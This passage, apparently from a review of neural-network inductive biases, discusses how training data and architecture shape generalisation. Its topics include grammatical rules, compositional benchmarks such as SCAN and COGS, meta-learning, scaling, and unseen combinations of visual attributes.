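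In that language, two-thirds of strings have *n* above 1, two-thirds of those have *n* above 2, and so on. Strings with *n* above 38 therefore make up (2/3)³⁸ of the total, or about one in five million. Their absence hardly affects a score based on typical strings, but these rare strings distinguish counting in general from counting up to some limit.

Whether to call the result a prior is partly a matter of terminology. Starting weights combined with brief training make some generalisations more likely than others, so they are an inductive bias in the sense used here. It is less clear that the network acquired the particular bias McCoy and Griffiths chose. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale and colleagues (2025) found that meta-learning on a single formal language could help as much as on 5,000, if the language encouraged the network to develop a useful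 mechanism such as a counter. The network may therefore have acquired a few reusable mechanisms rather than a general preference for simple rules.

### Predicting which cue a model will use

Researchers can know a model's bias in advance by choosing it, or they can measure a pretrained model and predict what it will do after fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why pretrained models often rely on superficial cues after fine-tuning even though their internal activity contains rich information about grammar.

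Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict whether a model will use a feature. The first is extractability, or how easily a classifier can read the feature from the pretrained model's activity. The second is the evidence for that feature in the fine-tuning data. They found that extractability predicts when fine-tuned models rely on a spurious cue.

*Sometimes less is more* makes a similar distinction in a 2026 study of small networks, with the terms "availability" and "predictivity". Predictivity is the probability that a feature gives the right label:

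αᵢ = P(y = sign(fᵢ(x)))

Here *y* is the label, either +1 or −1, and fᵢ(x) is the value of feature *i* for input *x*. Suppose a model learns to choose between "swim" and "swims" from 1,000 sentences. In 950 of them, the subject and the most recent noun are both singular or both plural. The subject has a predictivity of 1 and the most recent noun has a predictivity of 0.95. If the most recent noun is much easier to extract, the model may use it even though it gives the wrong verb in the other 50 sentences.

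To turn this into a forecast, we need to know how much evidence it takes to outweigh a difference in ease. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) approaches this through description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule and then correct its mistakes on the data. Suppose that stating the rule about the most recent noun takes 100 bits and stating the rule about the subject takes 500. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time needs about 0.29 bits per sentence for corrections. For *N* sentences, the totals are

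most recent noun: 100 + 0.29N

subject: 500

The first total is smaller up to about 1,400 sentences and the second is smaller after that, so a learner that minimises description length would change rules at that point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* compared such predicted switches with trained networks and found that the networks' out-of-domain performance matched the predictions for the dominant feature. But the networks moved gradually from one feature to another, while the calculation considers only rules that use entirely separate features.

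If no sentence separates the two rules, neither rule needs corrections, and the totals stay at 100 and 500 however large *N* becomes. More data of the same kind therefore never favours the subject rule. Question formation is such a case, since no training question separates the rules. Other sentences can still change the outcome by making one rule simpler to add. A model that already has to track the main clause to predict centre-embedded statements needs little extra to use it in questions. This is our interpretation, but it would explain why changing only the copied statements had such a large effect.

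This approach works only if somebody thinks of both features before measuring them. Linguists had described the rules for question formation decades earlier, but a model fine-tuned on a new dataset may use a cue that nobody has considered.

### Forecasting one run or many

Even good measurements of the data and the architecture may not be enough to predict what a single training run will do. In the experiments by McCoy and colleagues, the simple recurrent network with content-based attention had a median score of 64% on questions, but individual runs, which differed only in their random seeds, ranged from 17% to 90%. In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, by contrast, different small starting weights led to nearly the same similarities between items.

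An average over seeds can hide how individual runs behave. An average of 75% could mean that three-quarters of runs always follow the hierarchical rule, or that every run follows it for three-quarters of sentences, and the two cases give different forecasts. Qin and colleagues' stable runs fit the first case, and their unstable runs are closer to the second. For an unstable run, the forecast also depends on when training stops.

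The proportion of runs that settle on each rule is easier to predict, because it changes systematically with the data. Qin and colleagues could make the hierarchical rule more or less common by changing the proportion of centre-embedded statements. But with a mixed dataset, they could not have predicted from the data alone which rule a particular run would adopt. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences would not have helped, since it was perfect in every run.

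Estimating this proportion takes many runs. If 3 of 5 runs adopt a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is about 15% to 95%. If 30 of 50 do, it narrows to about 45% to 74%. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model 50 times, although repeating a fine-tuning run is much cheaper.

A developer who can write sentences that separate the two rules can do better than forecast which one a model will learn. They can test the finished model on those sentences to see which rule it learned in that particular training run, or they can add such sentences to the training data. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 such examples to the original 100,000, the model followed the hierarchical rule perfectly after a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a part of it that followed the linear rule.

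## New commands made of known words

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Learning a grammatical rule, for example, means being able to apply it to new words. Someone who has just learned the verb "to dax" can follow the instruction "dax twice" without having heard that phrase before.

### An argument from 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks do not explain this ability. They observed that people's abilities come in groups, a property they called systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

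A symbolic system builds each thought out of separate symbols, which makes it systematic almost automatically. To represent the first sentence as introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire), it needs a symbol for the relation, a symbol for each person and a way to combine them. With these it can also build introduced(Bill, Claire, Ann). A network may not have a separate part for Ann or for introducing, so it may be able to represent one sentence but not the other.

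Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as a list and make no mistakes, but a list would not explain why the language has all four sentences and not just three.

Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that ordinary networks have no architectural prior that guarantees systematicity. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, the two accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, and so could behave systematically. Their claim leaves open whether training can supply the missing bias.

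### Which kind of novelty fails

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins two sequences. These rules apply to every verb, so a learner that knows them and knows that "jump" means JUMP can carry out any command with "jump" in it.

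Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks from scratch, five times each, and varied which commands they held out for testing:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
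| "Jump" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks could handle new commands as long as the training set had similar ones. Even when trained on a random 4% of the commands, about 840, one network got about 93% of the rest right. Longer outputs were much harder, partly because the networks stopped too early. But when the researchers gave the best network the correct length of each output, its accuracy still rose only to 60.2%.

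The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" helps explain the failure with new verbs. The action LTURN also appears in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in combinations, whereas JUMP appeared only as the output of "jump". The network's internal activity for "run" was similar to its activity for "look" (0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but no training command had a similarity above 0.15 to "jump". In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, new knowledge spreads through overlap in hidden activity. A recurrent network is more complicated, but if something similar happens there, we would expect little of what it learned about "run" to carry over to "jump".

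The training data never show "jump" combining with other words as "run" does, so they are fully consistent with the rule that "jump" is always a complete command. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combined commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the other combinations was 38.3% with 8 added commands and 88.4% with 32. The network could learn how to use the verb, but it needed many more examples than a learner that already had the rules would.

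Even where accuracy was high, the network made odd errors. In a typical run of the "turn left" test, it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". We think this supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that success on one command does not guarantee success on a closely related one.

Designers can build in some of the missing structure. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a recurrent network designed to separate the two did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. The review in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but that their errors were still unsystematic.

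### From commands to sentence meanings

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) presents a similar test for the meanings of English sentences. Given "A balloon was drawn by Emma", a model must produce a logical formula stating that there is a balloon and that Emma drew it. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the same kinds as in training, but only 16–35% on sentences that required compositional generalisation.

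COGS tests 21 types of generalisation, in two main classes. Lexical generalisation puts a known word into a known structure where that word has not appeared before. Structural generalisation requires a new sentence structure. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" might appear only as grammatical objects in training and as subjects in the test.

*ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas in COGS are written have a large effect on performance. A model may therefore score low because of the notation, even if it can work out the meaning.

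### A new language in every episode

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer on many small invented languages instead of a single fixed one. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode works as follows:

1. A program draws a random grammar with seven words. Four name colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them.
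2. The program uses this grammar to produce 14 study examples, which are strings of words paired with rows of coloured circles, and 10 queries.
3. The network receives the study examples and a query as one long input and has to predict the query's output. It never sees the grammar.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. In the next episode, the same words can have different meanings.

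"Dax" may mean red in one episode and "repeat three times" in another, so the network has to learn how to work out meanings from the study examples rather than memorise them. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 different episodes, repeated 50 times, and then froze its weights, so it could learn a new grammar only in context. By contrast, McCoy and Griffiths's network, which had a distilled grammatical prior, kept adjusting its weights on each new language.

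Lake and Baroni tested the network and 25 people on the same new grammar. In one version of it, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. The functions work like this:

| Function | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| fep: repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep | red red red |
| blicket: put the first colour on both sides of the second | wif blicket dax | green red green |
| kiki: swap the outputs of the two sides | dax kiki lug | blue red |

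To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first works out "wif blicket dax", which gives green red green. "Kiki" then puts the output of "lug" in front, so the answer is blue green red green. A fourth colour word, "zup", has the same role as "jump" in SCAN, since it appears only by itself in the study examples but in combinations in the queries.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
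| Correct when the output was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When Lake and Baroni always took its most probable answer, the best training run got every query right. They also trained the same type of transformer in the ordinary way on just the 14 study examples. It got none of the queries right in any of ten runs, so the architecture alone does not explain the success.

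Lake and Baroni trained the network to make its human-like errors. In 20% of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with one from a procedure that imitated people's mistakes. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The comparison therefore shows that a network can learn both the rules and the human biases, but not that learning to combine words produces human-like errors by itself. A symbolic program with the correct grammar and the same biases predicted people's responses about as well as the network did.

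The network had a clearer advantage in a second task. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven invented instructions without seeing any examples. Most gave each word its own colour and kept the order of the words. A network trained on some participants' guesses predicted the other participants' guesses better than a symbolic program that encoded these tendencies. The network could also learn patterns that the researchers had not written into the program.

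### Shuffling the words of SCAN and COGS

For the two benchmarks, Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling the meanings of existing words. In SCAN, "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" exchanged places from one episode to the next, and so did the actions. Words such as "twice" and "and" kept their meanings. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
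|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 types of lexical generalisation | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | not given | 100% |
| COGS, 3 types of structural generalisation | not given | 100% |

The shuffling also changed what the training data contained. In the original "jump" test, the training set has no command such as "jump twice". After shuffling, "walk twice" can become "jump twice", paired with some other repeated action. The network must still infer what "jump" means in each episode, but its training data now include evidence that "jump" combines like the other verbs.

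For COGS, Lake and Baroni similarly specified groups of interchangeable words, including 406 common nouns and 103 proper nouns. Their network therefore did not have to discover these groups. They argue that a learner could plausibly do so from how words are used, and they may be right.

### Do the episodes supply the answer?

Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation grammars use a combination of functions that also occurred in training, if one ignores which word stands for which colour or function. Good results on these grammars could therefore come from recognising a familiar combination and matching it to new words. The network also made inconsistent errors. In one episode it confused a word meaning "twice" with another meaning "three times", although the study examples distinguished them.

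Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained only on correct answers, which had performed best. They kept the grammar that people had learned, generated 100 new query patterns and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 patterns, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

The model sometimes got the pattern "A surround B after B thrice" wrong, though it always got a very similar one right. The model's accuracy on this pattern was 46% overall, but it was only 16% when the colour that had appeared alone in the study examples was yellow and 62% when it was green, although the choice of colour should make no difference. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the study examples, which raised overall accuracy to about 65%. The query allows a second reading, and accepting that as well would raise overall accuracy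 from 46% to 70% in the original order and from about 65% to 86% with shuffling.

They also changed the function "repeat three times" to other numbers. Training had included functions with outputs of 2 to 8 colours, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour 9 times, or even just once. The failure at 9 may reflect a general difficulty with longer outputs. They also trained a new network without functions of length 4, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training had included shorter and longer repetitions. This failure is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that the network had learned a set of familiar functions more than a general idea of repetition.

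Lake and Baroni had acknowledged much of this in 2023. They wrote that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query differs from that episode's examples, but that it does not enable a standard network to handle episodes unlike those in training. They considered producing longer outputs a largely separate problem from systematicity. They also reported that the network could infer some functions absent from its training, and suggested that people may likewise improve their compositional skills through practice, though not through this procedure.

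We think this reply is a reasonable account of what the method can do, but it narrows the claim that the method answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even perfect behaviour would not be enough, because the original challenge was to explain why systematic minds are systematic. Without such an explanation, a developer also has little basis for assuming that a network that handles one set of commands correctly will handle another.

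The criticism is limited because nobody tested people on the new queries, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same way. The network also had only about 1.4 million weights and was trained on a single family of tasks, so its failures are weak evidence about what larger networks with more varied training can do.

### More data and larger networks

Early studies of scale were discouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on questions that required compositional generalisation, but these questions remained difficult at every size tested. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of language models that translated sentences into formal representations. When fine-tuned, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models were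 better at learning from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, obtained a more positive result with artificial tasks whose parts they could control exactly. Each task turns a list of numbers *x* into another list:

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx)

Each Θₖ is a table of weights called a module, and zₖ sets how strongly the task uses that module, where 0 means not at all. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Ω is a final table that all tasks share. A task combines a few modules, much as a command combines a few words. The network receives *x* and a description of the task. The test uses combinations of modules that were absent from its training.

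Redhardt and colleagues used ordinary fully connected networks with no special structure for combining modules. The networks did better on new combinations as the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' outputs accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held for six ways of describing the task, including in words and through a set of examples.

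Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible reason why a larger network did not use its extra capacity to memorise the training tasks. They proved that a network can compute all the tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of combinations grows much faster. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32, for example, raises the number of possible sets of three from 560 to 4,960. Memorising every combination therefore soon becomes far more complex than learning the modules, and networks tend to favour simpler solutions. The proof shows that the compact solution exists, but not that training will always find it.

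Scale helped only if the training tasks covered the modules well enough. The networks did worse when some modules were rare in training or when the modules formed two groups that never appeared together. In the second case, Redhardt and colleagues proved that different rules can give the same outputs on all the training tasks but different outputs on the new combinations. SCAN's "jump" test has a similar gap in its training commands, which never combine "jump" with the words that modify other verbs. Adding more commands of the same kind would not fill that gap.

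Differences in training coverage may therefore partly explain the disagreement with the earlier studies. Tests such as SCAN and COGS leave deliberate gaps in the training data, whereas these artificial tasks could fill them. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, observes that larger datasets can help by reducing how much a model needs to generalise. This can't fully explain the results on the artificial tasks, because the largest experiments held out at least 99% of the tasks. For real text, as Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, researchers mostly do not know what the underlying parts are, so they cannot easily check whether the data cover them.

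Pretraining on large amounts of text had not solved the problem by 2023. GPT-4 scored 58% on the few-shot task with coloured circles, compared with 80.7% for people. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the GPT-4 score from Lake and Baroni's supplementary material. GPT-4's results are poor evidence about current models.

Woydt and colleagues criticise the meta-learning network for answering in a single step, without checking its guesses against the study examples. They see promise in newer reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. A fair test of current models would need newly invented grammars, because SCAN has been public for years and its answers may be in their training data.

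### Where the structure came from

In the most successful experiments, the network had no built-in rules for combining words. The transformer learned to combine them from its training tasks, and it could not do so after ordinary training on the study examples alone. The bias is therefore a learned prior. But researchers had designed the training tasks so that every grammar consisted of words with stable meanings and functions that applied to them. Redhardt and colleagues also designed their artificial modules to be compositional. The networks had to discover this structure, but the researchers had ensured that using it reduced errors.

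Knowing which combinations such a network was trained on is more useful for predicting how it will handle a new command than knowing whether it has learned every word. For example, the meta-learning network became less accurate as the number of repetitions rose from 2 to 8, in line with how rarely each length had occurred in training. Someone who had counted the functions in the training episodes could have predicted where it would start to fail.

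## Unseen combinations of visual attributes

Images can also combine familiar attributes in new ways. For example, a classifier trained on green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles may then be tested on a green circle. Experiments on this problem resemble the SCAN experiments, but they withhold combinations of visual attributes rather than of words. If the images have only a few attributes, we can list the combinations that the training data cover.

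### Rules and stored examples

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used a single missing combination to measure two biases separately. In their illustration, a learner has to call each object a "dax" or a "fep". Green objects are daxes and purple ones are feps, whatever their shape, but the learner has to work this out from examples. The test is always a green circle, which never appears in training. There are three training sets of the same size:

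| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Green ("dax") | 50% in every set | test only |
| Purple ("fep") | cue conflict 0%, zero-shot 50%, partial exposure 25% | cue conflict 50%, zero-shot 0%, partial exposure 25% |

In the cue-conflict set, every dax is a green diamond and every fep is a purple circle. Colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the learner's answer for the green circle shows which feature it relies on more. In the zero-shot set, every object is a diamond, so the shape in the test is new to the learner. The partial-exposure set includes circles, but all of them are purple.

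A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that explain the names. An exemplar-based learner compares all of a new object's features with those of the examples it has seen. After zero-shot training, both call the green circle a dax. The rule-based learner does so because the rule "green means dax" applies, and the exemplar-based learner because the only examples that resemble the circle are green diamonds, which are daxes.

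After partial exposure, they differ. The rule-based learner has seen that purple diamonds and purple circles are both feps, so it ignores shape and still answers "dax". For the exemplar-based learner, the green circle matches the daxes in colour and some of the feps in shape, which leaves it undecided. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore define

feature bias = accuracy after cue-conflict training − 0.5

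exemplar bias = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

A purely rule-based learner has an exemplar bias of zero. Exemplar bias describes a learner's behaviour, so a network with a high score does not necessarily store its training examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues checked the measure on points in a plane, using methods whose biases they already knew. A classifier limited to a straight boundary had an exemplar bias of zero, and a method that predicts from similarity to the training points had a high bias. Small neural networks fell in between, and their bias increased as they became wider.

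### Film reviews and blond men

Dasgupta and colleagues applied the same test to real data by training a recurrent network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. On the missing combination, accuracy was 84% after zero-shot training but only 30% after partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. Accuracy was 20% after cue-conflict training, so the word was much easier for the network to learn than the sentiment.

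A learner that favoured neither feature would score about 50% after partial exposure, so the network's 30% probably reflects its preference for the easier feature as well as a tendency to use every feature. Experiments on photographs of faces help to separate these two causes. Dasgupta and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on six pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick. The exemplar bias varied with how easy the attributes were to learn, but their analysis found that some of it remained when both were equally easy.

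This bias can make additional data harmful. A ResNet trained to recognise men from photographs that included blond women but no blond men correctly classified 60% of blond men. When the blond women were left out of the training data, it classified 75% correctly. The photographs of blond women were consistent with the correct way to recognise men, but they also made blond hair a sign that someone was a woman.

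Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this is more than sensitivity to a correlation between the two features. They compared partial exposure with other training sets that had the same correlation, 0.58, and the networks did much better when trained on those. We find this comparison not fully convincing because, by their formula, any other training set with that correlation must contain some examples of the test combination. In one of the comparisons on faces, such examples made up an eighth of the training data, which could explain much of the improvement.

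### Counting seen and unseen pairs

With only two values per feature, an experimenter can't vary coverage very much. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used two attributes with *n* values each, and showed the network each value in combination with only *k* values of the other attribute. Of the n² possible pairs, the network sees nk in training and n(n − k) only in the test. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, it sees 8 of the 16 pairs:

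| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Circle | unseen | seen | seen | unseen |
| Triangle | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |
| Star | seen | unseen | unseen | seen |

Each pair can appear in many images. If the objects also appear in 8 positions and at 12 angles, the 8 seen pairs give 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 training images. The experimenter can therefore increase the number of images without adding pairs, or add pairs while keeping the number of images the same.

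Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to name both attributes. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on new images of the seen pairs. The researchers report that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen pairs, although in every dataset the drop for at least one attribute was only 3% to 17%.

On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This is probably because each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training, and an unseen pair combines it with the third. A network that uses colour as a clue to the digit will therefore tend to rule out the correct answer.

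### More images or more combinations

Quadrupling the number of training images hardly helped. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on unseen pairs still fell by 60% to 80%. This test is weak because with k = 1 each shape has only one colour, as in the cue-conflict set, so more images could not be used to tell which feature each label refers to. A better test used real photographs of objects on a robot arm with k = 2, where the pairs do contain that information, and more images of the same pairs did not help there either.

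Making the training images more varied helped much more. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values per attribute, and also when they trained on more pairs of the same values. One comparison used ten digits and ten colours, with the number of training images held at 60,000. A ResNet-50 scored 66% on unseen pairs after training on 40 of the 100 pairs, and 95% after training on 80. A vision transformer scored 71% and 94.5%. Doubling the number of training pairs therefore made much more difference than changing the architecture.

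An additional combination reduced accuracy in the experiment with blond men but not in these experiments, probably because the new combinations affected the correlation between attributes differently. Adding blond women but no blond men makes hair colour a clue to sex. In the experiments with *n* and *k*, new combinations are added for every value at the same time, so each attribute becomes a weaker clue to the other. With ten colours and k = 8, knowing the colour rules out only two of the ten digits.

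High coverage still doesn't guarantee success. On a set of irregular shapes that Uselis and colleagues designed to be hard to tell apart, a ResNet-50 trained on each value with 13 of its 14 possible partners scored only 80% on the remaining pairs. Their figures are also optimistic, because they used the test pairs to choose the best point in training, which a developer with no images of the missing pairs cannot do.

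### When two partners are enough

To explain how variety helps, Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' internal features. They tested whether the features of a pair were approximately the sum of one part for each attribute:

u(square, green) = u(square) + u(green)

If this holds exactly, a learner can work out the features of an unseen pair from pairs it has seen. In the table above, the network never sees a green square, but

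u(square, green) = u(square, blue) − u(circle, blue) + u(circle, green)

The two blue parts cancel, as do the two circle parts, which leaves a square part and a green part. Similar chains give all eight unseen pairs. With k = 1 there are no such chains, because no two seen pairs share a value. Uselis and colleagues proved that, for any *n*, k = 2 is enough for a perfect classifier if the features are exactly additive and the parts for different values are sufficiently independent.

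The proof assumes a learner that already has additive features, and the networks tested acquired such features only from varied training. When training covered less than about 10% of the pairs, the features didn't reliably distinguish the values. Between about 25% and 75%, a new classifier trained on all the pairs could read both attributes perfectly from the features, but the original network scored only 60% to 80% on unseen pairs. Above 75%, sums of parts accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the features, and accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% for most datasets. Additivity and accuracy rose together, but no experiment changed additivity alone, so the link between them still rests partly on theory.

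Pretraining might supply additive features as a learned prior. Uselis and colleagues tested this in several pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. They calculated each attribute value's contribution to a model's features from its pairings with two values of the other attribute. In every dataset, the best model named at least one attribute correctly in over 90% of unseen pairs, but no model was perfect throughout. CLIP was best with colour, and DINOv2 with attributes such as shape and orientation.

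Pretrained models still benefited from seeing more pairs. On the irregular shapes, a small classifier using DINOv2's features scored 70% on unseen pairs when trained on a quarter of the pairs, and 95% when trained on 93% of them. Many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a pretraining dataset of 400 million captioned images.

### How much the missing combination shares with training

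When images have more than two attributes, the number of missing combinations is not enough to describe a test. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) also controlled how similar the missing combinations were to the training data. Their index *c* is the smallest number of attributes that a test image may share with the closest training combination.

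Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour, and the test image shows a small blue cube. With c = 2, the training images include at least one combination that differs from the test image in only one attribute, such as a small red cube. With c = 1, the training images may include small things, blue things and cubes, but never two of these attributes together. With c = 0, some attribute values do not appear in the training images.

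The study trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets. In the main experiments, about 60% of each dataset was for training, whatever the value of *c*. An answer counted as correct only if the network named every relevant attribute correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and for a design with a separate network for each attribute:

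| Dataset and design | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (4 attributes), ResNet-18 | 0 | 21 | 87 | 98 |
| dSprites, separate networks | 0 | 61 | 100 | 97 |
| I-RAVEN (3 attributes), ResNet-18 | 0 | 11 | 18 | – |
| I-RAVEN, separate networks | 0 | 76 | 96 | – |

Both datasets consist of simple drawn shapes. The zeros for c = 0 don't contradict the zero-shot results of Dasgupta and colleagues, because their networks could ignore the new value, whereas these networks had to output a label for it that never appeared in training.

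Accuracy usually rose with *c*, but one vision transformer scored 95% on dSprites with *c* = 2 and 60% with *c* = 3. Training for up to 240 times as long did not help in the cases that Camposampiero and colleagues tried, unlike in the grammar experiments, where transformers eventually adopted the hierarchical rule.

Camposampiero and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than models trained from scratch, whereas Uselis and colleagues had found that pretraining helped. Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned their models, which may have overwritten useful features, while Uselis and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Neither study tested whether this explains the different results.

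### Attribute Invariant Networks

Using a separate network for each attribute worked well but required many more weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which keep only a small part separate. In the version they tested, based on ResNet-18, an image is processed as follows:

1. Each attribute has its own first convolutional layer, which produces its own version of the image.
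2. One shared network processes each version separately, using the same weights every time.
3. A separate output layer for each attribute names its value.

The aim is attribute invariance, which means that changing an object's colour shouldn't affect the network's answer about its shape. This is the same idea as the built-in symmetries discussed earlier, but Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages independence between attributes without guaranteeing it. Mistakes about colour never adjust the first layer for shape, but they still adjust the shared network, and the first layer for shape can still pass on information about colour.

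With c = 1, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 85.5 | 85.3 | 96.1 |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| dSprites | 21.4 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

The new design's published average gain over ResNet-18 is 23.4 percentage points, which matches the average for the five datasets other than CLEVR. With CLEVR included, the average is 24.5 points, about four-fifths of the gain from using separate networks. The new design adds 6.4% to 16% more weights, compared with a published 300% to 600% for separate networks. Its saving in computation is probably much smaller than its saving in weights, because the shared network still has to run once for each attribute.

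ResNet-18 is also a fairly weak baseline. On dSprites, DenseNet-121, another standard network, scored 56%, only 5 points below the Attribute Invariant Network. On Shapes3D, the best standard network scored 88%, 3 points above the Attribute Invariant Network, but on I-RAVEN the best standard network was 21 points behind. The results show most clearly that a small amount of separation can greatly improve a small network on some datasets.

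### Variety of data against design

On dSprites, changing which combinations were missing made more difference than changing the design. Raising *c* from 1 to 3 improved ResNet-18's score from 21% to 98%, while changing the design with *c* still at 1 improved the score to 61%. On I-RAVEN, changing the design made more difference. Raising *c* from 1 to 2 improved ResNet-18 by only 6 points, while switching to the Attribute Invariant Network with *c* still at 1 added 55 points.

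We think a developer should usually start by adding more combinations of attributes to the training data. This helped ordinary networks in most of these experiments and does not require changing the model. But six attributes with ten values each have a million combinations, and no dataset is likely to cover most of them. A design that separates attributes is then more valuable, although the developer must know the relevant attributes and label them in the training data. Neither approach enabled a network to name a value whose label it had never seen.

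### Forecasting accuracy on a missing combination

As in the grammar experiments, accuracy on ordinary test images helps little with this forecast. A table of the combinations in the training data is more useful. If the missing combination includes a value the model must name but has never seen, the forecast should be close to zero. Otherwise, the developer should check how many attributes the combination shares with its closest neighbours in training, and how many partners each of its values has there. A value with only one partner, such as blond hair when all the blond people were women, is a warning sign.

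How well models generalise also depends on which attributes are combined. Camposampiero and colleagues found that new combinations of shape and size were difficult for almost every architecture on several datasets, while some combinations involving the colour of a wall or an object were much easier. A forecast for one pair of attributes may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same coverage.

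The developer can estimate a model's accuracy on a missing combination by removing some known combinations from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on them. Removing just one can be very misleading. In the dSprites experiments with c = 1, Camposampiero and colleagues held out one additional combination as a check. Almost every model scored 100% on it, but accuracy on the main test ranged from 9% to 61%. A single removed combination probably still has many close neighbours in the training data. Removing several at a time is therefore better, chosen so that they share as little with the remaining data as the missing combination does.

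## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law behind it

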